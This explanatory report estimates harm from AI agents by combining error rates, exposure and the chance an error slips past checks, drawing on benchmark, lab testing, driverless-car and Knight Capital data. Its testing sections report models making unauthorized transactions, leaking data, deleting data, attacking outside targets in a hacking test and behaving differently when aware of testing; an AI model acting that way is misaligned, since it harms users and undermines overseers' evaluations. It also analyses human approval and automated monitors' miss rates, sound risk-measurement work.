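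People did better on long tasks than this model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, and the model therefore predicts about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from failed subtasks, though the result could also come from combining results from people of different ability.

He changed his mind about AI agents in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

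chance of success = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and λ sets the time scale. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, a 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies a 99% horizon of 3 seconds, compared with 51 seconds under a constant hazard. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, but its 99% horizons are about 20 times longer. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain, and this range matters most for actions with serious consequences.

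The curve can also mislead about what happens during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The hazard is constant within every task, but average success drops from 75% to 62% as length doubles from 10 to 20 minutes, and only from 47% to 44% as it doubles from 100 to 200 minutes. The hazard seems to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from easy tasks.

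Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the kinds that METR and Hamilton fitted can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task. He proposes running every task twice. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard rises during each run, the chance that both short runs succeed should be higher.

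This method gives no clear support for a falling hazard in any model when applied to METR's data. For five leading models in an earlier release of the data, it suggests that the hazard rises at least some of the time. In the current release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao's result also rests on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, including that a long task is like a short one that lasts longer. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether an agent's tenth hour is riskier than its first.

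*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives METR's current results, which use a larger task suite called Time Horizon 1.1. Newer models complete so many of these tasks that the estimates increasingly depend on how METR analyzes the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one mistake in its statistical model cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

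A longer horizon is good evidence that a model fails less often, but weaker evidence about p, because METR's measure scores an agent that stops and reports a problem the same as one that wrecks the database.

### Tests for destructive actions

Developers now test for harmful actions directly. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous, the permissions were complicated and some of the files or accounts looked alike, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default, a set of instructions that tells the model when to ask the user before acting.

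| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent out improperly | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under the same policy, Astra's rate of destructive actions was negligible, but it still made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 4.3%. An analyst who looked only at destructive actions would miss these errors.

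OpenAI based its simulated coding tasks on its own staff's past use of Codex, its coding agent. Each model wrote a new final turn for each conversation, while another AI model simulated the tools' responses. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 for Sol (0.135%). These rates are per final turn, which may include many actions. The flags also depend on the monitor's judgement, so they are not a count of confirmed damage.

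On Anthropic's own test of destructive behavior, Claude Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview. These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's because the two companies used different tasks. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its study of the model's internal workings indicated that the model recognized such actions as transgressive while taking them.

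Both companies released newer models in November 2026, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The rates above are for the earlier models.

### What a clean test allows

A rate of 0.0% in a test leaves room for errors in use. Suppose an agent makes no errors in 1,000 independent trials. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^1,000. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

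(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

A true rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 errors in a million actions. The real number may be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 clean trials can't establish that. As a shortcut, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that an agent errs less than once in a million actions takes about 3 million clean trials. (The 6% limit given earlier for 60 clean trials comes from a slightly stricter calculation, which allows a 2.5% chance instead of 5%.)

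Trials that resemble one another provide less information. If testers run 20 scenarios 50 times each, they have 1,000 trials but only 20 situations. In the worst case, where every run of a scenario ends the same way, getting through all 20 without a failure is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14% across new scenarios. Repeated runs do tend to agree. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all runs of a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

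### From the test to actual use

The limit of 3 divided by the number of trials applies to situations like those in the test, and real users may bring easier or harder ones. OpenAI made its workplace tests adversarial, so Astra's 4.3% rate of unauthorized transactions probably overstates the rate in ordinary office work. A test can also understate the rate, since it may leave out the situations that cause errors.

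Small changes in the wording of instructions can change the error rate a lot. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A company whose instructions are vaguer than the tester's could therefore see a rate 30 times higher.

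Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original staff conversations. OpenAI still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol after removing the tasks where either model voiced suspicion. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found that the model voiced awareness of being tested in about half of samples at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

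Some researchers are uneasy about how quickly specific failures have disappeared. Ryan Greenblatt helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier OpenAI models misbehaved seriously while working on difficult ExploitGym problems. Transformer reported that he was not encouraged by several such behaviors going from common in GPT-5.6 to nearly absent in Astra. Training can remove the behaviors that developers know to look for and leave similar ones in place. OpenAI counters that it built several of the tests after training had finished and did not create training exercises aimed at the planted flags. That makes it less likely that the model practiced directly for the tests, but results from a hacking exercise with two planted services are still weak evidence of how it would handle refunds.

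A shop can avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring p on its own work. If a clerk checks a random sample of 1,000 proposed refunds and finds 10 wrong, the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. She should sample large refunds separately, because their error rate may be higher, and repeat the check whenever the vendor changes the model.

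## How many consequential actions a system takes

Once the shop knows its model's error rate, it needs to know the exposure, N, which is the number of refunds the model handles. If nothing else changes, expected errors grow in proportion to N. If the model starts handling ten times as many refunds, its error rate has to fall from 1% to 0.1% to keep the expected number of errors the same.

### What to count

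N counts only consequential actions. If a system makes five tool calls to issue a refund and four of them only read information, such as the order or the refund policy, the refund counts as one action. A bad lookup does harm only if it leads to a wrong refund, and the error rate for refunds already includes those errors.

One command can also do many things. If an agent sends a wrong email to 5,000 customers and each copy does $1 of damage, an analyst can count one action that costs $5,000 or 5,000 actions that cost $1 each. Both methods give the same expected harm. But an analyst who takes N from a log of commands and S from the cost of a single email will underestimate the loss by a factor of 5,000.

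### Choosing the denominator

Suppose the shop switches to a newer model that makes half as many errors per refund, while its business grows. The agent runs for 100 hours a month before and after the switch.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 1,000 | 3,000 | |
| Customers asking for refunds | 800 | 1,200 | |
| Wrong refunds | 10 | 15 | Up 50% |
| Errors per refund | 1% | 0.5% | Down 50% |
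| Errors per customer | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | None |
| Errors per hour | 0.10 | 0.15 | Up 50% |

The vendor can truthfully advertise that the error rate per refund has halved. But each customer now asks for more refunds, so a customer is just as likely as before to be affected by an error. The shop's accountant has 50% more wrong payments to deal with.

Any of these rates gives the right total when multiplied by the matching exposure. For example, 3,000 refunds at 0.5% and 1,200 customers at 0.0125 both come to 15. The choice matters for forecasts, because a forecast assumes the rate will hold while the exposure changes. An error rate per hour won't hold if the next model works twice as fast. Anthropic reported in a 2026 study that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, but the number of actions in those hours depends on the model's speed and on how many copies run at once.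 For an agent, the rate per action or per task of a given kind is usually steadier.

### Tools that let agents act

A shop can count refunds in its own records, but researchers studying AI agents in general have to use indirect measures, such as the number of tools available to agents. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. They all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. Developers package the tools in programs called MCP servers, and Stein found 19,388 of these servers on the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery.

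He sorted the tools into three classes by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and planning aids, analyze data or concepts. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency, which is close to the definition of a consequential action. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned the classes, and human experts who labeled samples of the tools agreed with it 81% of the time.

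The number of public tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, and monthly downloads of the servers rose from 80,000 to 14 million. Over the full 16 months, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%, mostly because developers adopted general-purpose tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study, gives a starting share of 24% instead of the paper's 27%, and the same final share of 65%. Neither document explains the difference, but the summary probably used an earlier version of the data, because several of its other figures end in January 2026 while the paper's end in February. The 27% figure is the better one to cite because the paper also describes the method.

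Downloads of action tools grew mainly because total downloads rose 175-fold, while action tools' share of the total rose 2.4-fold. Multiplying the two suggests that downloads of action tools rose roughly 400-fold, although the two series start two months apart.

The number of actions agents took may not have grown 400-fold, because a download records only an installation, and an installed tool may run a million times or never. Download counts leave out the use of remote servers and of connectors built into chatbots. They can also overstate use, since a coding agent that starts on a fresh virtual machine may install the same server again every time. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures, and he cautions that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

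The 65% is also a share of downloads, not actions. Stein had download counts for each server but not for each tool, so he counted every download as one use of every tool on the server. A developer who installs a file server only to let an agent read documents also adds to the count for its editing tools. Action tools make up 65% of downloads but 36% of the tools that developers published. Neither figure gives the share of tool calls that change something, since an agent may read twenty files for every one it edits.

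It is also hard to tell from tool counts which kinds of action agents take, and the formula needs a separate figure for each kind. A browser tool can fill in a form, buy a flight or download malware, but the data count all of these as the same tool. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Tool counts work better for narrow tools with one obvious use, such as sending cryptocurrency. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Servers mainly for software development and other IT work still received 90% of all downloads.

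### What a million tool calls contained

Tool calls measure actions more directly than downloads do. For its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Claude read each call in context and labeled it.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

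The 0.8% share amounts to about 8,000 actions in this sample, which covers only part of the traffic on one company's service. If agents got 1% of these actions wrong (an invented rate), the sample would contain 80 irreversible mistakes. Ten times the traffic would bring 800 such mistakes, even if the share stayed at 0.8%.

The safeguard figure can't be applied to those 8,000 irreversible actions because it is an average over all calls. About 200,000 calls had no visible safeguard, and these could include all of the irreversible actions or none of them. Anthropic did find that human involvement was less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

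Anthropic's researchers checked the labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. The labels may also miss some human involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see. Some of the actions may never have happened, since Anthropic can't tell whether the trades Claude orders go through and believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. The sample also covers only one provider over a few months, and nearly half of it is software engineering.

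Sampling by tool call also makes it hard to estimate rates per job. A programming job with 300 file edits is 300 times as likely to appear in the sample as a job with one call. Suppose a typical job takes 100 calls and 0.8% of calls are irreversible. If those calls are spread at random, about 55% of jobs include at least one. If they are concentrated in a few jobs, the figure could be below 1%. Anthropic can't link API calls into sessions, so it can't tell from its data which figure is closer to the truth.

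In Claude Code, where whole sessions can be studied, users' habits directly affect N, the number of consequential actions. Someone who spends ten seconds approving each action can approve at most 360 an hour. Automatic approval removes that limit, and the most experienced users turn it on about twice as often as newer ones. A turn is the stretch in which Claude works before it stops or the user interrupts, and the median turn still lasts only about 45 seconds. The longest turns have grown, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before declining somewhat. Experienced users interrupt Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

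### Twice the code, a steady share of reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, counting both the actions and some of the errors. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which other developers usually review before it takes effect. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

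The company reached that level in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total rose 3.1-fold because it also had more active developers. By the end, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI. How much of the growth AI caused is less certain, because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The main estimate is that adoption and continued use raised a developer's output about 1.5-fold.

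Developers can undo a bad change with another pull request, called a revert. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly during the study, but tracking only that share can hide a rise in the number of reverts, because the total number of pull requests grew. If the share had stayed the same, reverts would have risen 2.09-fold per developer and 3.1-fold across the company.

That calculation relies on the steady share, and its result is a little too high. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold at the level of AI use in April 2026, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold in the same model. Subtracting the other types of pull request from the early-2025 average leaves about 0.7 reverts per developer per month, which would rise to about 1.0. With roughly 1.5 times as many active developers, the company would have about twice as many reverts as before.

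Whether the revert rate rose or fell depends on the denominator. The changes below follow from the researchers' estimates of each quantity at April 2026 levels of AI use.

| Reverts per | Approximate change |
|---|---|
| Developer per month | Up 40% |
| Day on which a developer was active | Up 25% |
| Pull request | Down 20% |
| Line of code changed | Down 35% |

The rate per line looks best because pull requests got longer, with the median growing from 35 lines to 61. The researchers say some of this growth may be wordier AI-written code. If so, the extra lines lower the rate without making anything safer. A company deciding how many people it needs to handle faulty changes should look at the number of reverts per month.

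Counting reverts misses some errors because developers often repair a bad change with a new one instead. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, although the data doesn't show whether the bugs were old or new. When output is growing quickly, the delay between a change and its revert also matters. Some of this month's reverts undo changes from last month's smaller batch, so dividing them by this month's larger batch understates the share of changes that are reverted.

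Errors grow in proportion to N only if nothing else changes, and at this company the checks changed. The number of people reviewing code grew 1.5-fold while pull requests tripled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The revert share didn't jump, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

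### Driverless miles

Self-driving cars have better exposure data than office agents because their operators record every mile. But a car makes many decisions in each mile, and a crash happens only when something goes wrong and neither the car nor anyone else prevents the collision. The crash rate per mile therefore combines the number of decisions per mile with p and q, much as an insurer's claim frequency does.

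Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Six months earlier, its published total was 170.7 million. Part of the increase comes from adding Atlanta to the data. The table compares the two totals. Its airbag counts are sums of Waymo's figures for each type of crash, and the other counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

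| Severity of crash | Crashes to Dec. 2025 | Crashes to June 2026 | Per million miles, to Dec. 2025 | Per million miles, to June 2026 | Human benchmark, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 120 | About 180 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 48 | 79 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The rate of injury crashes fell by about 6% while their number rose by half. The rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed hardly changed, but their number rose by 65%. Waymo advises comparing rates, since a growing fleet will have more collisions even as it becomes safer. Rates are the right measure of how well the cars drive, but a hospital or an insurer planning for next year also needs the number of crashes.

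Rounded to the nearest hundredth, the rate for the worst crashes halved because the miles increased while the count stayed at about three. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles. The count may also change, since Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

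Some miles are also harder to drive safely than others. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If a fleet moved from Phoenix to San Francisco, its crash rate could rise without any change in the software. Waymo adjusts for this by weighting the human benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive most.

The definition of a crash matters as much as the choice of miles. Operators of automated cars have to report even minor contact, while human drivers often don't report small collisions. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and estimated that only 22% were serious enough for a police report. Comparing all 736 with police records of human crashes would overstate the automated cars'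 relative crash rate more than fourfold.

The crashes counted must also have happened during the miles used as the denominator. Waymo had 89 crashes that would merit a police report, but a person was supervising the car in 25 of them. Dividing the other 64 by the roughly 50 million driverless miles in the study period gives 1.3 crashes per million miles. Including the supervised crashes would raise the rate to 1.8, almost 40% too high.

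Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so some of them are other drivers' errors. For expected harm, fault matters less than what would have happened without the service. At the benchmark rate, human drivers covering the same 271.3 million miles would have had about 436 airbag crashes instead of 79. A larger N for Waymo therefore means fewer crashes overall when driverless trips replace human driving, but it adds some risk, even at 0.29 crashes per million miles, when people would otherwise have skipped the trip or taken a train.

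## Whether an error is stopped before it takes effect

Calculating the pass-through probability q requires counting the errors that someone corrected in time, which a crash rate like Waymo's leaves out. At the shop, five of the model's ten wrong refunds each month get through, so q is 0.5.

The shop can count its refunds and check a sample for errors. To calculate q, it also has to know how many errors got past its checks, and nobody keeps a record of those. The reviewers' approval rate doesn't determine q. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. At that rate, q would be 0 if 3% of the requested actions were dangerous and users refused exactly those, but 0.97 if users refused 3% of requests at random.

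### A formula for automation

Srivastava and Sah, who invented the lending example in the first section, built their February 2026 analysis around this quantity. Their formula gives the expected loss from a single decision:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

F stands for a failure of the system, such as a wrong credit decision, H for harm, S for the size of the loss, and A for the level of automation, from 0 to 1. The vertical bar means "given". P(F) is the probability that a decision fails, which corresponds to p. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure does harm at a given level of automation, which corresponds to q. E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs, which corresponds to the average loss per error that takes effect, (1 − u) × S + u × C.

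A decision either does harm or doesn't, so if harmless decisions cause no loss, the expected loss is P(H) × E[S | H]. If harm never happens without a failure, P(H) is the probability of a failure times the probability that the failure does harm, or P(F) × P(H | F, A). Substituting this for P(H) gives the formula.

Srivastava and Sah also assume that the failure rate is the same at every level of automation. This assumption matters when a company wants to predict the effect of automating more, because the prediction changes q but keeps p fixed. An analyst who measures all three terms in one working system doesn't need it. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that the assumption can fail, for example if a company tests its most automated systems more thoroughly.

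They then prove that P(H | F, A) equals the probability that the system carries out a failed output, provided that every failure it carries out does harm. This is useful because a company can observe which outputs its system carries out, and can change that with an approval step or a faster off switch. The condition doesn't hold if, for example, a lender wrongly refuses a loan but corrects the refusal before the applicant loses anything.

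In the lending example, the expected loss per decision is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 in the highly automated process and 0.03 × 0.15 × $50,000 = $225 with human review, or $1,275,000 and $225,000 a month. Srivastava and Sah assumed every input. The automation levels, 0.9 and 0.1, aren't used in the calculation because the framework has no rule for turning a level into a probability. In another example, they pair the same probability of 0.15 with an automation level of 0.3.

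The formula has no term for correcting harmful decisions. Suppose the lender could correct half of them in time, at a cost of $2,000 each. The average loss per harmful decision would fall from $50,000 to $26,000, and the monthly loss in the automated process would fall from $1,275,000 to $663,000. An analyst can enter the lower average as E[S | H], but she may overlook corrections because the formula doesn't mention them.

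*Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI* applies the same formula to 203 financial incidents from a public database. Failures in highly automated systems were 5.76 times as likely to do harm as failures in human-supervised ones. That is close to the ratio of 85% to 15% in the lending example, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.53 to 8.37, and the paper used keywords to code the incidents. Srivastava and Sah say that a credible estimate needs experts to judge each system's level of automation. Public databases, like insurers' claims records, omit most failures that someone stopped.

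### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1 a fault in its automated trading software cost it more than $460 million. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

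The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had written new code for the router, but a technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and some of that morning's orders carried a marker that switched it on. The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had traded enough shares for the customer, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop, and nobody had tested the function afterward. It kept sending orders, and in about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

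When a fault repeats, the number of wrong actions depends on the system's speed and on the detection delay, counted here until the actions actually stop:

wrong actions that take effect = wrong actions per minute × minutes until they stop

Knight made about 89,000 errors a minute for 45 minutes, or 4 million in total. A shop clerk who issues one refund every two minutes from a faulty price list makes 30 errors if someone stops her after an hour. An agent that issues 50 refunds a minute makes 3,000 in the same hour. The shop would have to stop the agent within 36 seconds to limit it to 30 errors.

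Knight's senior employees noticed large positions building up as the market opened, but they couldn't tell where the positions came from, and Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made the problem worse because the old function then started running on those servers too.

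Knight had also missed a chance to prevent the trades. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

An automatic limit could have stopped the router without anyone reading an email or finding the cause. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but it hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the router. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second. At that average pace, an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within about a second.

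Knight's q may not look bad when expressed as a share. If the fault could have continued at the same pace through the whole trading day of six and a half hours, stopping it after 45 minutes prevented 88% of the wrong trades. The other 12% cost $460 million. When a fault repeats quickly, a company needs to know how many errors will get through before it can stop them, because even a small share may be enough to ruin it.

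The refund shop can use the same reasoning to decide how often to review its agent. Suppose the agent issues 50 refunds per working day, and an update makes it get every one wrong. If the fault is equally likely to start at any time, it runs on average for half the interval between reviews. A weekly review lets through about 125 wrong refunds and a daily review about 25. At an average of $44 each, reviewing daily instead of weekly saves $4,400 per fault. The saving comes from stopping later refunds, since a review can't stop those the agent has already paid.

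### Why one loss doesn't give a probability

Srivastava and Sah use Knight as a case study. They put the loss at $440 million, the automation level at 0.9 and the largest possible loss at $500 million, and then solve their formula for the failure probability:

$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million, so P(F) ≈ 0.98

Knight lost $440 million in one deployment, but the left side of the formula is an average over many deployments. Using the loss as that average wrongly implies that failure was nearly certain each time Knight deployed new software. If the true average had been that high, Knight would have lost hundreds of millions of dollars almost every time it updated its software.

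The calculated failure probability also depends on things unrelated to the chance of failure. If Knight had stopped the router sooner and lost only $220 million, the same calculation would give 49%, even though the technician would have made the same mistake. With the SEC's figure of $460 million, the calculation gives 102%.

To estimate P(F), an analyst has to know how many deployments went well. Suppose Knight had made 500 similar deployments and one had failed. P(F) would then be about 0.2%, and the expected loss per deployment would be about $900,000 instead of $441 million. An expected loss of $900,000 might justify paying a second technician to check the installation, while $441 million would justify almost any precaution, including no longer updating the software.

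The error weakens the paper's case for better testing more than its case for closer oversight. Srivastava and Sah estimate that better testing would have cut the expected loss by 90%, to $45 million, by lowering P(F) from 0.98 to 0.1. That estimate has no basis without the 0.98. They also estimate that closer oversight would have cut the loss by 83%, by lowering q from 0.9 to 0.15. That percentage is the same at any failure rate, but the 0.15 is an assumption, and the 0.9 is an automation level that they use as if it were a probability.

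### How often people stop dangerous actions

In the lending example, human reviewers catch 85% of failures. When Anthropic tested more than a thousand people on dangerous commands, the participants let through about 85% of them.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment where an agent asked permission before it acted. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. In total, 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, so q is about 0.86.

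The testers also did worse in long sessions. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, probably because people stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. Some of the drop could also come from differences between testers, if those who got through 50 requests had clicked fastest from the start.

It is hard to say how well 13.6% represents people at work. The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which may have made them more careful than usual.

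Working developers report similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. For at least one type, 64% did so often. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, which is not a significant difference. A careful code reviewer may therefore still have a high q for actions, and a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

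Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Wu and colleagues found that the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures come from volunteers describing their own behavior, so they can't supply a value for q. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions, and without such records a company can't work out q afterward.

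People can do much better when they have time and know what the result should be. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote small programs with an agent that sometimes inserted a defect. The code still passed the basic automatic tests, so participants could find the defect only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running extra tests. They fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39%. The share ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers.

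Participants' confidence did not reliably show whether they had succeeded. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. A company may therefore learn more from how long its reviewers took than from asking them whether they checked properly.

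If reviewers in the lending example caught 13.6% of failures, the expected loss would be about $1,296,000 a month, slightly more than in the highly automated process, where 15% of failures don't go through. If they caught 39%, the loss would be about $908,000. Human review costs $100,000 a month, so it pays for itself only if it stops at least 22% of failures. Loan officers may be better or worse at catching failures than either group of programmers, so the lender would need to test its own staff before paying for the review.

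### How often an automated check stops them

Anthropic's alternative to asking the user is Claude Code's auto mode, in which another AI model blocks proposed actions it considers dangerous or outside what the user wanted. In the August test, auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, so its q was 0.11. The share it blocked didn't fall in long sessions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans that month.

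A catch rate means little without the rate of wrongly blocked actions, since a check that blocks everything catches every dangerous command but makes the agent useless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports both error rates for an earlier version of auto mode's check. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

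With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The drop in the miss rate from 17% in March to 11% in August doesn't show how much auto mode improved, because the August commands were designed to be obviously dangerous, while the March cases were real misjudgements by an agent trying to help.

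Anthropic also took real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database. In flagged sessions with auto mode, the rate was 2.4%.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of each type it flagged. If it had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer.

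Anthropic designed these tests, ran them on its own product and published the August results in the announcement that made the product the default. Two independent studies, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested automated checks on deliberately difficult tasks. In both, the checks missed a much larger share of harmful actions than in Anthropic's tests.

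In August, Anthropic claimed that auto mode does better than the average user clicking through requests. It doesn't present auto mode as better than a careful person. In March it said that someone who already reviews every action carefully might be worse off with auto mode, and in August it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The 13.6% supports the August claim for the commands in the test. The testers had nothing personally at stake, but the gap of 75 percentage points is probably too large for that alone to explain.

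### Two checks together

A company might let a command run only if an automated check allows it and a person approves it. Anthropic reported that its automated check, auto mode, blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused 6 commands that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
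| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone missed 116 commands. Adding the testers stops 6 of those, which lowers q from 11.0% to 10.4%. For a company that starts with human approval alone, adding auto mode reduces the number of missed commands from 910 to 110.

The combined q equals the product of the two separate miss rates only if the checks are independent, meaning that a person is just as likely to catch a command that auto mode missed as one that it blocked. In that case, q would be 0.110 × 0.864 = 0.095, or about 100 commands. However, the testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference if the commands were all separate cases, though the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands.

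The correct calculation uses the second check's miss rate on the errors that reach it:

combined q = first check's q × share of its misses that the second check also misses

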